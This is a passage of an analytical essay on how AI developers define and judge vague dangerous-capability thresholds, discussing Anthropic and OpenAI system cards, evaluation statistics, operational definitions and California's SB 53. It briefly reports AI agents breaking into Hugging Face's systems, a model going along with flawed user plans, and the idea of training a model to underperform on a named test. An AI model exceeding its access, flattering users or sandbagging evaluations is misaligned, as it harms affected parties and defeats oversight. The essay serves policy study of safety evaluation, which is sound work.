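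These are reasons not to treat the table as a decision. It is still more informative evidence for the decision-maker than a single number, and a regulator who had already chosen an interpretation of the threshold could use it directly.

#### Giving a verdict only where all readings agree

The evaluator might announce a crossing only if a separate 95 per cent test supports it under each reading of the threshold, and announce "not crossed" only if the opposite test supports that under each reading. Fine's theory of vagueness similarly counts a vague statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, and as false only if it is false on all of them.

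Making an announcement only when every test supports it also answers part of the argument against decision rules. Suppose one of the listed readings is right, but nobody knows which. A false announcement would require the test for that reading to go wrong, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The error rate still depends on which reading is right, but it is no more than 5 per cent for any reading on the list.

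The drawback is that she often has nothing to announce. In the example, neither trial produces a verdict. Given the original data, there is at least an 87 per cent probability that some readings put the model above the limit and others put it below, whatever the correlation between the readings. With four times the data, that probability is over 99 per cent, so a larger trial makes it more certain that she will have nothing to announce.

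The rule doesn't cover what a developer should do before a crossing is announced. If the default is to release the model with ordinary safeguards, the developer benefits from vague wording, because each additional defensible reading makes an announcement less likely, and enough of them might prevent one entirely.

#### Treating the threshold as crossed unless every reading rules it out

A cautious developer can reverse that default and install the safeguards unless the data exclude a crossing on every reading. In the example, it would install them after either trial, because the original data don't exclude an uplift above 2 on any of the three readings and the larger trial excludes it only on the first.

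This rule still limits the more dangerous error, which is clearing a model that has crossed the threshold. The evaluator would make that error only if the test under the correct reading gave the wrong result, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The rule also puts the burden of vague wording on the developer that wrote it, much as courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. This gives a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards a reason to clarify the threshold or run a larger trial.

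False alarms have no similar limit. If the first reading is correct and the true uplift under it is 1.5, the developer in the example will almost always install safeguards that the threshold didn't require. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm a missed crossing would do.

The rule also becomes useless if the list includes a very lenient reading, such as one that counts any help at all as "meaningful". A trial can't rule out a tiny improvement, so the developer would have to treat nearly every model as having crossed the threshold, including ones that help nobody. To prevent this, someone has to decide which readings are defensible, a judgment that has no error rate.

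When a missed threshold crossing could be catastrophic, this is still the best of the four approaches for deciding what to do. It is much less useful for persuading others, because "we could not rule it out" may mean that the trial was small, the wording was vague, or the model is dangerous.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Anthropic had a version of the cautious rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them.

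Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks related to weapons. Some outside testers also reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still evaluating the model and could not rule out the need for Level 3 safeguards. It wrote that it might remove them if it found that the ordinary ones were enough.

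Anthropic presented the uncertainty about Opus 4 as a shortage of evidence, saying that a model's status takes longer to determine as it gets closer to a threshold. But the document describes the threshold in two ways. A footnote quotes it as significant assistance in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, while the main text refers to people seeking significant help to "create/obtain and deploy" them. The first wording suggests that help at one stage is enough, while the second may require help with both acquiring and deploying a weapon. More testing could have shown how much Opus 4 helped at each stage, but not which wording applied.

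Anthropic's staff may have been working from a more exact definition. The company withheld details of the threats it had prioritised because it didn't want to encourage attempts at misuse. It disclosed that it was unsure how long someone would need access to the model to gain uplift. A trial could help answer that, but the answer also depends on how much time the threshold allows. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the doubt about Opus 4 was statistical and how much was definitional.

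OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating it as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) couldn't "say for sure" that the model could "enable" a novice to do this, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible.

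OpenAI described the first of these phrases as "our defined threshold", but the outcome in the framework is the creation of a known threat rather than severe harm. OpenAI was probably paraphrasing in the announcement, but the difference affects what would count as definitive evidence.

OpenAI used the same formula for GPT-5 the following month. More than a year later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still concluded that OpenAI's newest model should "precautionarily" be treated as High in biology and chemistry. It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion, but did not say what result would change it.

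The Astra card also applies the cautious rule to the scoring of individual tests. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80 per cent, but it refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper bound on what the model knew, which raised the score to 90 per cent. With this adjustment, Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for the High level instead of two.

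OpenAI was more willing to rule out the Critical level in biology, because Astra scored below the indicative thresholds on all four tests in the new set for that level. For three of these tests, OpenAI wrote that setting an indicative threshold was "difficult", and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The fourth test involves predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble. Astra scored 0.528 on it, against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. Both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI may have had good reasons for choosing 0.6, but whether a company can "rule out" a crossing depends on where it sets the thresholds as well as on the scores.

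### Did evidence or interpretation settle Astra's status?

Astra's cybersecurity abilities are a better test of the practice because OpenAI went from doubt to a firm conclusion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) based the doubt on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that Astra "may meet" the threshold and announced on 1 September that it believed Astra did.

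OpenAI's decision to act in August, before the final verdict in September, mattered more for protecting against Astra than the verdict did. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. It estimated that this kind of monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A significant number of projects were still on hold on 18 August. Some of these measures were also a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools followed directly from the doubt about its status.

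OpenAI attributed the verdict to more evidence and evaluations. The strongest evidence it published comes from two long tests in which specialists gave Astra a widely used, well-protected program and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The specialists were allowed to supervise for safety and check the results, but not to offer ideas or steer the research.

One target was a web browser. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and after another 12 hours it succeeded against the official release. The other target was the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra found several unknown flaws in it and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

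*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from Irregular, an outside company that tests the security abilities of AI models. Irregular set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest category. Irregular thought that attackers with Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but added that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

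This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI. The two organisations tested different targets, and OpenAI may have elicited more capability from the model, since it ran Astra at very high reasoning effort with up to 64 subordinate agents. They may also have meant different things by "hardened". In one of Irregular's successful attacks on a browser component, the evaluators had turned off the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. OpenAI's browser test ended with an attack on the official release, which most people would call hardened, though perhaps not "fully" hardened.

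Most terms in the framework's first condition for the Critical level, which concerns attacks that exploit unknown flaws, have a reading on which the published evidence is enough and another on which it isn't:

| Term | Reading that the evidence supports | Reading that it does not clearly support |
|---|---|---|
| "Many" | Two or more systems | Dozens of systems |
| "Hardened" | A released product with its usual protections | Irregular's "fully hardened" targets |
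| "Without human intervention" | Nobody guides the research | Nobody gives any instruction after the first |
| "All severity levels" | The most severe flaws are within reach | Successful attacks at every level of severity |

The number of systems ranges from two, on a strict reading of "hardened" and "critical", to more than a dozen on a generous one. OpenAI's specialists tested one browser and one kernel. In another internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 smaller targets, mostly through previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI noted that it relies on further layers of protection around such software. Irregular also found flaws in databases and mobile devices.

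The framework's alternative condition, which concerns new kinds of attack, doesn't require "many" systems, so the browser and kernel tests might be enough to meet it. OpenAI's summaries of the verdict follow the first condition, including the one in its *Safety overview* (2026), which mentions "many well-protected systems". But the company has not said which condition Astra met, or whether it met both.

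One of two plausible accounts of what happened between 7 August and 1 September is that OpenAI had a fixed idea of "many" and "hardened" all along and obtained results that satisfied it. Some of the evidence probably was new, since one internal benchmark included flaws that became public as late as August. But that benchmark covers only the JavaScript engine V8, so it shows how well Astra can attack one system and provides little evidence of how many systems it can attack.

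Alternatively, the results may already have met a loose reading of the threshold by 7 August, and OpenAI may have settled on that reading afterwards. The dates of the browser and kernel tests would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI has not published them. It also hasn't published how many systems count as "many" or which protections make a system "hardened". New evidence is the simpler explanation and the one OpenAI gives, but the public record doesn't show whether the company also had to decide how to interpret the threshold. If it had written down a number of systems and the required protections in early August, outsiders could have checked the September results against them.

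## Making the definition more precise, and what that costs

If OpenAI had written down what it meant by "many" and "hardened" before testing Astra, it would have moved closer to an operational definition, which specifies a quantity by the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), arguing that a concept means no more than the operations people use to apply it. Few philosophers now accept this for every concept, but engineers use operational definitions constantly because they let strangers compare results.

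### Hardness, a quantity defined by its test

In ordinary speech, a hard metal resists scratching, denting or wear, and a metal that resists one of these well may resist another less well. The Rockwell C test for hardened steel replaces these meanings with one procedure. A machine presses a diamond cone into the steel with a small force, raises the force fifteenfold for a few seconds, then returns to the small force, leaving the cone deeper than it was at the start. The hardness is 100 minus the extra depth in units of 0.002 mm, so an extra depth of 0.08 mm gives 100 − 0.08/0.002 = 60.

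Unlike the two inspectors of the shaft, two laboratories that disagree about a steel's Rockwell hardness can't both be right. A little definitional uncertainty remains, because the standard test methods allow a range of times for holding the force. Steel keeps yielding slightly under load, so a longer hold gives a lower number. National metrology institutes have agreed on exact times and speeds for their own comparisons.

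A toolmaker, however, wants drills that last. Two steels with the same Rockwell number can wear at different rates, for example because one contains more hard carbide particles. The test gives a clear answer to a narrower question, so the toolmaker still has to find out how well the Rockwell number predicts wear, which she can do by using some drills until they wear out.

### An operational version of the novice threshold

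A developer could make "meaningful uplift to novices" more precise in the same way. The version below takes most of its details from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so existing data can show how it would work.

| Element | Operational version |
|---|---|
| People | Adults studying for or holding a first degree in science or engineering, with at most two weeks' practice in the main laboratory techniques |
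| Baseline | The internet, with all AI tools blocked |
| Task | The trial's core sequence of three laboratory tasks |
| Time | Eight weeks, working alone, with unlimited attempts |
| Measure | Percentage who complete the sequence with the model minus percentage who complete it without, counting dropouts as failures |
| Limit | 10 percentage points |

The developer could also adopt a cautious rule and clear a model only if the 95 per cent interval for the difference ends below 10 points. The interval in the trial ran from about −10 to +7 points, so by this rule the models of mid-2025 had not crossed the threshold. The result is approximate, because some participants had no science background. But two evaluators with the same data would now reach the same verdict, whereas under the original wording they could disagree about at least six choices.

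The limit matters as much as the rest of the definition. If the limit had been "at least double", the same trial could not have cleared the models. Writing down 10 points lets the public see how much extra success the developer is prepared to accept, which is unclear from the word "meaningful". Whether 10 is the right number still has to be justified separately.

The defined quantity may still not track the risk. Suppose most would-be attackers fail because they can't obtain materials, and a model raises their chance of obtaining them from 2 to 10 per cent but doesn't help in the laboratory, where 6.6 per cent succeed with or without it. The chance of completing both steps rises from 0.13 to 0.66 per cent, a fivefold increase. Because the trial supplies its participants with materials, it would show no difference, and the developer would confidently clear the model.

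The toolmaker could check the Rockwell number against worn-out drills, but biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check an uplift trial against them. The argument that the trial tracks the risk has to come from threat modelling, and experts may disagree about that as much as they disagreed about "meaningful". This disagreement is more useful, though, because an expert who thinks that acquisition is the main obstacle can say so before the trial and propose a second task.

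The operational version also takes a long time to apply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic released that model only six weeks after its predecessor. An eight-week trial can't finish in that time, even before counting the time to recruit participants and analyse the results. The developer could test every third model and assume that the others fall in between, or it could use a quick written test instead, but then it would again have to argue that written scores predict success in the laboratory.

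### Ambiguity on an engineer's drawing

Engineers have names for the kinds of uncertainty that an operational definition separates. ISO 17450-2 (2012), an international standard on specifying the geometry of manufactured parts, distinguishes the uncertainty of a measurement from the "ambiguity of specification" that remains when someone applies a drawing to a real part. A third term, "ambiguity of the description of the function", applies when the drawing doesn't fully capture what the part has to do.

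For the slightly oval shaft, the gauge's error of 0.001 mm is measurement uncertainty. The specification doesn't give the direction in which to measure the diameter, which is ambiguity of specification. Even a well-defined diameter may not determine whether the shaft will turn smoothly in its bearing, and this is ambiguity in the description of the function. The operational version of the novice threshold nearly eliminates the ambiguity of specification but leaves considerable doubt about function.

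The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* instead counts definitional uncertainty as part of measurement uncertainty. Under the vocabulary, the inspector of the shaft would report about 0.0025 mm, while under the engineering standard she would report 0.001 mm and assign the rest to the designer. The total uncertainty is the same, but the engineering convention makes it clearer who can reduce it. A companion standard, ISO 8015, assigns both kinds of ambiguity to the party that writes the specification and measurement uncertainty to the party that checks the part.

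If AI developers adopted this convention, a laboratory hired to run an uplift trial would be responsible for its recruitment and statistics, and the developer for defining "meaningful". The developer could then no longer attribute all of its doubt to the immature science of evaluation.

Engineers also have an easy way to handle incomplete drawings, which is to use defaults. Under ISO 14405-1, if a drawing gives only a diameter and its tolerance, the diameter means the distance between two opposite points, and every such distance has to be within the tolerance. The designer can choose another meaning by adding a symbol. AI developers have no such defaults. A standards body could supply some, for example that the comparison group has no AI unless the threshold names another baseline. A default could be useful even if it weren't the best choice for every threshold, because a developer that disliked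 it would have to write down an alternative.

### Anthropic's revision of May 2026

Anthropic tried to define CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, more precisely in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The new text is more than a paragraph long and has four footnotes. Anthropic printed it beside the old text in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

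| | Before version 3.3 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "Threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| How much help | "Significantly" | Enough to "functionally substitute" for one of a "small number" of world-leading specialists (for example, hundreds) |
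| What work | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Designing and deploying an agent, "end-to-end" |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

With the new version, an evaluator knows roughly who should take part in a trial and which tools the comparison group may use. "Functionally substitute" also suggests testing generalists who have the model against specialists, which "significantly help" didn't.

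The figures are only examples, though, and they cover wide ranges. "Millions of dollars" fits a programme with $2 million and one with $50 million. "Hundreds" of specialists could mean 200 or 900, and matching the 900th-best specialist in the world is presumably easier than matching the 200th. The footnotes don't specify how closely the model has to match a specialist, or in how many fields.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the Opus 4.8 system card, it called the same change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". The company had also described its April change to the AI research threshold in two ways.

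Mowshowitz agrees that the change is a "revision" but rejects calling it a "clarification". He objects that the new wording counts only one obstacle, the shortage of leading specialists, when many lesser obstacles together protect the world from such weapons. He suspects that a well-funded state could succeed with second-tier virologists, and he doubts that a model has to support the whole project to be dangerous. He can see why Anthropic might take the new position, but thinks it set the threshold too high. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also describes the change as a revision that raises the threshold, and questions Anthropic's decision not to run new evaluations for that model. Anthropic relied on automated tests alone because Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already examined.

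Mowshowitz calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, which goes slightly too far. The new threshold requires more help from the model but a lower level of harm. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The 2023 baseline may also make the new threshold easier to reach than the old one, if the old one is read as measuring help relative to current tools.

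Anthropic said it believed that the arguments in past system cards for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. That is probably true, but it would be true of almost any threshold that was harder to cross than the old one. Outsiders needed the opposite assurance, that a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

### Would the old wording have given Mythos 5 the same verdict?

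That question came up within two weeks, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said the model was "near the border" and the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

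That conclusion rested mainly on two weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgment was poor. It tended to go along with a user's plan, sometimes after noticing a flaw. These weaknesses are good evidence that Mythos 5 can't replace a world-leading specialist, but weaker evidence that it can't significantly help a team whose experts can supply the ideas and catch the mistakes.

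Under the old wording, significant help was enough, and Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to give "significant assistance" even to experts in biology. The old example of a "moderately resourced" team doesn't exclude a richer one. The harm condition makes it easier to argue that the threshold was not crossed, because the old wording required damage far beyond COVID-19's. But the weaknesses that Anthropic found most disqualifying concern the model's scientific ability, not the size of the catastrophe. So an outsider reading the old text would probably have concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, or at least that Anthropic could not rule it out.

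There is also good evidence on Anthropic's side. According to its later summary, Anthropic found Mythos Preview below the threshold under the old wording because of limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and the ability to sort good hypotheses from bad. It was apparently already asking whether a model could do a leading scientist's thinking. If it had applied the old wording to Mythos 5 in the same way, it would probably have reached the same verdict, with the same hesitation.

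So the answer depends on whose reading of the old wording one uses. Anthropic could truthfully call the change a clarification of what it had meant, even though critics could also truthfully say that the new wording required more. Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by stating whether Mythos 5 met the threshold under each wording. Before metrologists redefined the kilogram in 2019, they compared the old and new definitions to make sure that ordinary weights would not noticeably change. Mowshowitz had similarly hoped that Anthropic would say explicitly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

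The verdict had little effect on the safeguards Anthropic installed immediately. Its policy calls for extending existing protections to more uses when a model passes the threshold, and Anthropic did roughly that anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5 with new filters on advanced biology research, and planned to give only vetted users access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5.

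The verdict mattered more for security. For models past this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights to roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of obtaining the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, although the company did not think such states were prioritizing this. A "crossed" verdict would have made the gap between the recommendation and Anthropic's own security harder to overlook.

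By September, testing had begun to show the strengths and limits of the new wording. Anthropic had experts rate Claude Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). No expert had yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. One chemist gave it a 0, while two others rated it on a par with a knowledgeable expert.

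Anthropic also repeated its crop disease exercise, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This looks like evidence of substitution, at least on one task. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, but still judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, citing the model's weak ideas, poor judgment and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. The revised wording suggested a sensible experiment but did not specify what result would count as crossing the threshold.

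### The case for settling the definition first

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that disputes of this kind are much easier to handle before anyone has a result. They worked at Pattern Labs, which later became Irregular and tested Astra. They recommend starting with the decision that an evaluation should inform, then describing the threat, choosing the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and only then setting the threshold.

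Their paper lists three properties a threshold needs. It should be reasonably convenient to measure. It should correspond strongly to the threat, so that there is reason to think a model at that level makes the harm more likely. And it should be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it.

"Significantly help" fails on the last of these properties, while the operational version of the novice threshold does well on it but is weaker on correspondence with the threat. Gekker and colleagues need all three properties, and their example of software developers who attack critical infrastructure from inside their own company shows how hard that is. One possible threshold is that a model can write malicious code and move through the company's network while remaining undetected "with high probability" by standard security software. This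 corresponds closely to the threat, but experts could still disagree over whether 70 per cent is a high probability.

They argue from experience, not from a comparison of evaluations with and without fixed thresholds, and they note that experimental validation would be valuable. Their reasoning is still persuasive, because an evaluator who argues for a strict definition before a test doesn't know whom it will favour. After the test everyone knows, and a developer with a finished model has a strong interest in a particular definition.

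Precise wording also makes later changes visible. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, models are asked to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use. In June, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading all the screening methods for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it changed this to meeting every criterion for all ten pathogens on all methods, which is far more demanding. The change may be innocent, because under the June text a model could reach "high concern" without reaching "low concern", which looks like a drafting error. Anthropic also planned to drop the test because it doubted that the scores meant much. But anyone can find the change by comparing the two definitions, whereas nobody outside Anthropic would have known if it had quietly begun to take "significantly" to mean something stronger.

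### The case for leaving it open

Developers often don't know in advance what the dangerous capability will look like. Gekker and colleagues concede that defining every threat beforehand is often unfeasible, and recommend refining the list as work proceeds. A definition built around one laboratory procedure would miss a model that found an easier route, while the vague phrase would cover that route, but only if someone thought to look for it.

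Anthropic moved away from fixed tests for this reason in October 2024. Its first policy relied on evaluations chosen in advance. The second required the company to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" or may be too cautious. Anthropic's most accurate tests were also changing so often that board approval of each one had become impractical.

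Fixed tests also saturate. On a set of virology questions that include images, human experts average 22 per cent, and Anthropic treats a score at or above that level as notable. Anthropic reported 47 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. Both scores are far above 22 per cent, so that level no longer distinguishes one new model from another. This is a stronger objection to defining a threshold by a test score than to defining it precisely. The operational version above compares two groups of people in a laboratory, so it would still distinguish models that help a little from models that help a lot, at least until almost everyone with a model succeeded.

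Some of Anthropic's early requirements were exact but proved unhelpful. The company had committed to evaluating models every three months. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and said the extra time had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval to six months. The same policy required a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, but the available techniques could not give confident predictions about such a buffer.

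Exact limits can also be gamed. Manufacturers in the United States, for example, could raise the fibre figure on a food label by adding purified fibres, whether or not these had the health benefits of whole grains. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration narrowed the definition of fibre, so that added fibre counts only if the agency finds that it benefits health. The new definition probably tracks health better, by leaving more to the agency's judgment.

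An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on the named task while leaving its other abilities intact, or could stop improving it at 9 points of uplift. A partial remedy is to publish the people, baseline, measure and limit but keep the exact task secret, and to deposit it with an outside body before the trial. Another is to trigger safeguards automatically when a result is above the limit, but require a broader review before a result below it can clear a model. OpenAI's indicative thresholds in effect do the reverse, because its panel can easily justify ending its review when scores are low.

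### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated the same choice. A rule, such as a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, settles what is forbidden before anyone drives, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to settle it afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow treated this timing as the essential difference between the two and asked when each is cheaper.

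A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to investigate the matter in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to guess what a court will decide and the court has to work it out in each case. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often and resemble one another, since lawmakers do the work only once. When situations are rare and varied, standards are better, because lawmakers writing rules would spend effort on cases that never arise.

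Suppose a precise threshold takes 300 days of expert work to write and 10 days to apply to each model, while a vague one takes 50 days to write and 60 to apply. Both take a total of 350 days for five models, and after that, the precise threshold takes less work. Anthropic published verdicts on its novel weapons threshold for at least five models between April and September 2026, so with these figures, a precise threshold would have made up for its extra writing time within half a year. But Anthropic also rewrote the threshold in that time. If threats and models change so fast that a precise definition lasts for only three or four verdicts, the vague one takes less work.

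Kaplow also separates precision from simplicity. A rule can include as many distinctions as a court would draw, so it need not catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, as people often complain rules do. A developer worried that a laboratory trial overlooks acquisition could add a second trial and count a positive result in either as crossing the threshold. The threshold would be longer and more expensive to apply, but no vaguer.

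The analogy fails in one important respect, because much of the case for legal standards depends on a neutral judge. A court that interprets "excessive speed" has no stake in the driver's case, and its decision guides later courts. A developer interprets "significantly" for its own model, can keep its reasoning private, and need not follow it next time. Anthropic itself thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged whether developers' arguments were adequate. Until such third parties exist, open wording gives the developer more freedom than a legal standard would give a driver.

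### Figures for harm in Californian law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines a rule with a standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's advanced model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

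The figures specify the scale of the harm, so the legal definition is clearer than the one in Anthropic's policy, which contains no figures. But the statute doesn't quantify how likely the incident has to be or how much the model has to contribute. If attackers used a model to plan an attack that injured 60 people, one lawyer could argue that the model contributed materially only if the attack would have failed without it. Another could argue that any help beyond the trivial was enough. Counting the injured exactly does little to reduce the uncertainty, since most of it comes from elsewhere.

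"Expert-level assistance" is similarly open to interpretation. According to Anthropic, two biologists who tested Mythos 5 rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. That would be expert-level on an ordinary reading, but Anthropic's novel weapons threshold requires something much rarer. The law also doesn't specify whether the assistance has to match an expert's throughout or only in places.

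SB 53 does include part of a baseline. It excludes the risk from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose model that underlies a chatbot. The comparison is therefore with today's public sources without AI. This avoids the fixed date in OpenAI's policy and prevents each new model from raising the baseline for the next. However, the exclusion covers information, not skill. Mythos 5 was good at combining and extending published findings, but rarely went beyond them in ways reviewers considered new. If a model combines twenty papers that a novice would never have found, each fact is public, but the combination may not have been accessible in a similar form.

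The law lets companies set their own capability thresholds. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Anthropic defines its two weapons thresholds the same way in its legal framework as in its voluntary policy, so terms such as "significantly help" and "functionally substitute" now have some legal force. A company can be penalized for a false or misleading statement about compliance, but the vaguer the threshold, the harder it is to disprove a company's claim that its model has not crossed it.

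Under the law, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If a company rewrote a threshold in its legal framework as Anthropic rewrote its policy in May, a regulator might have to decide whether the change was material, and would first have to establish what the old wording meant.
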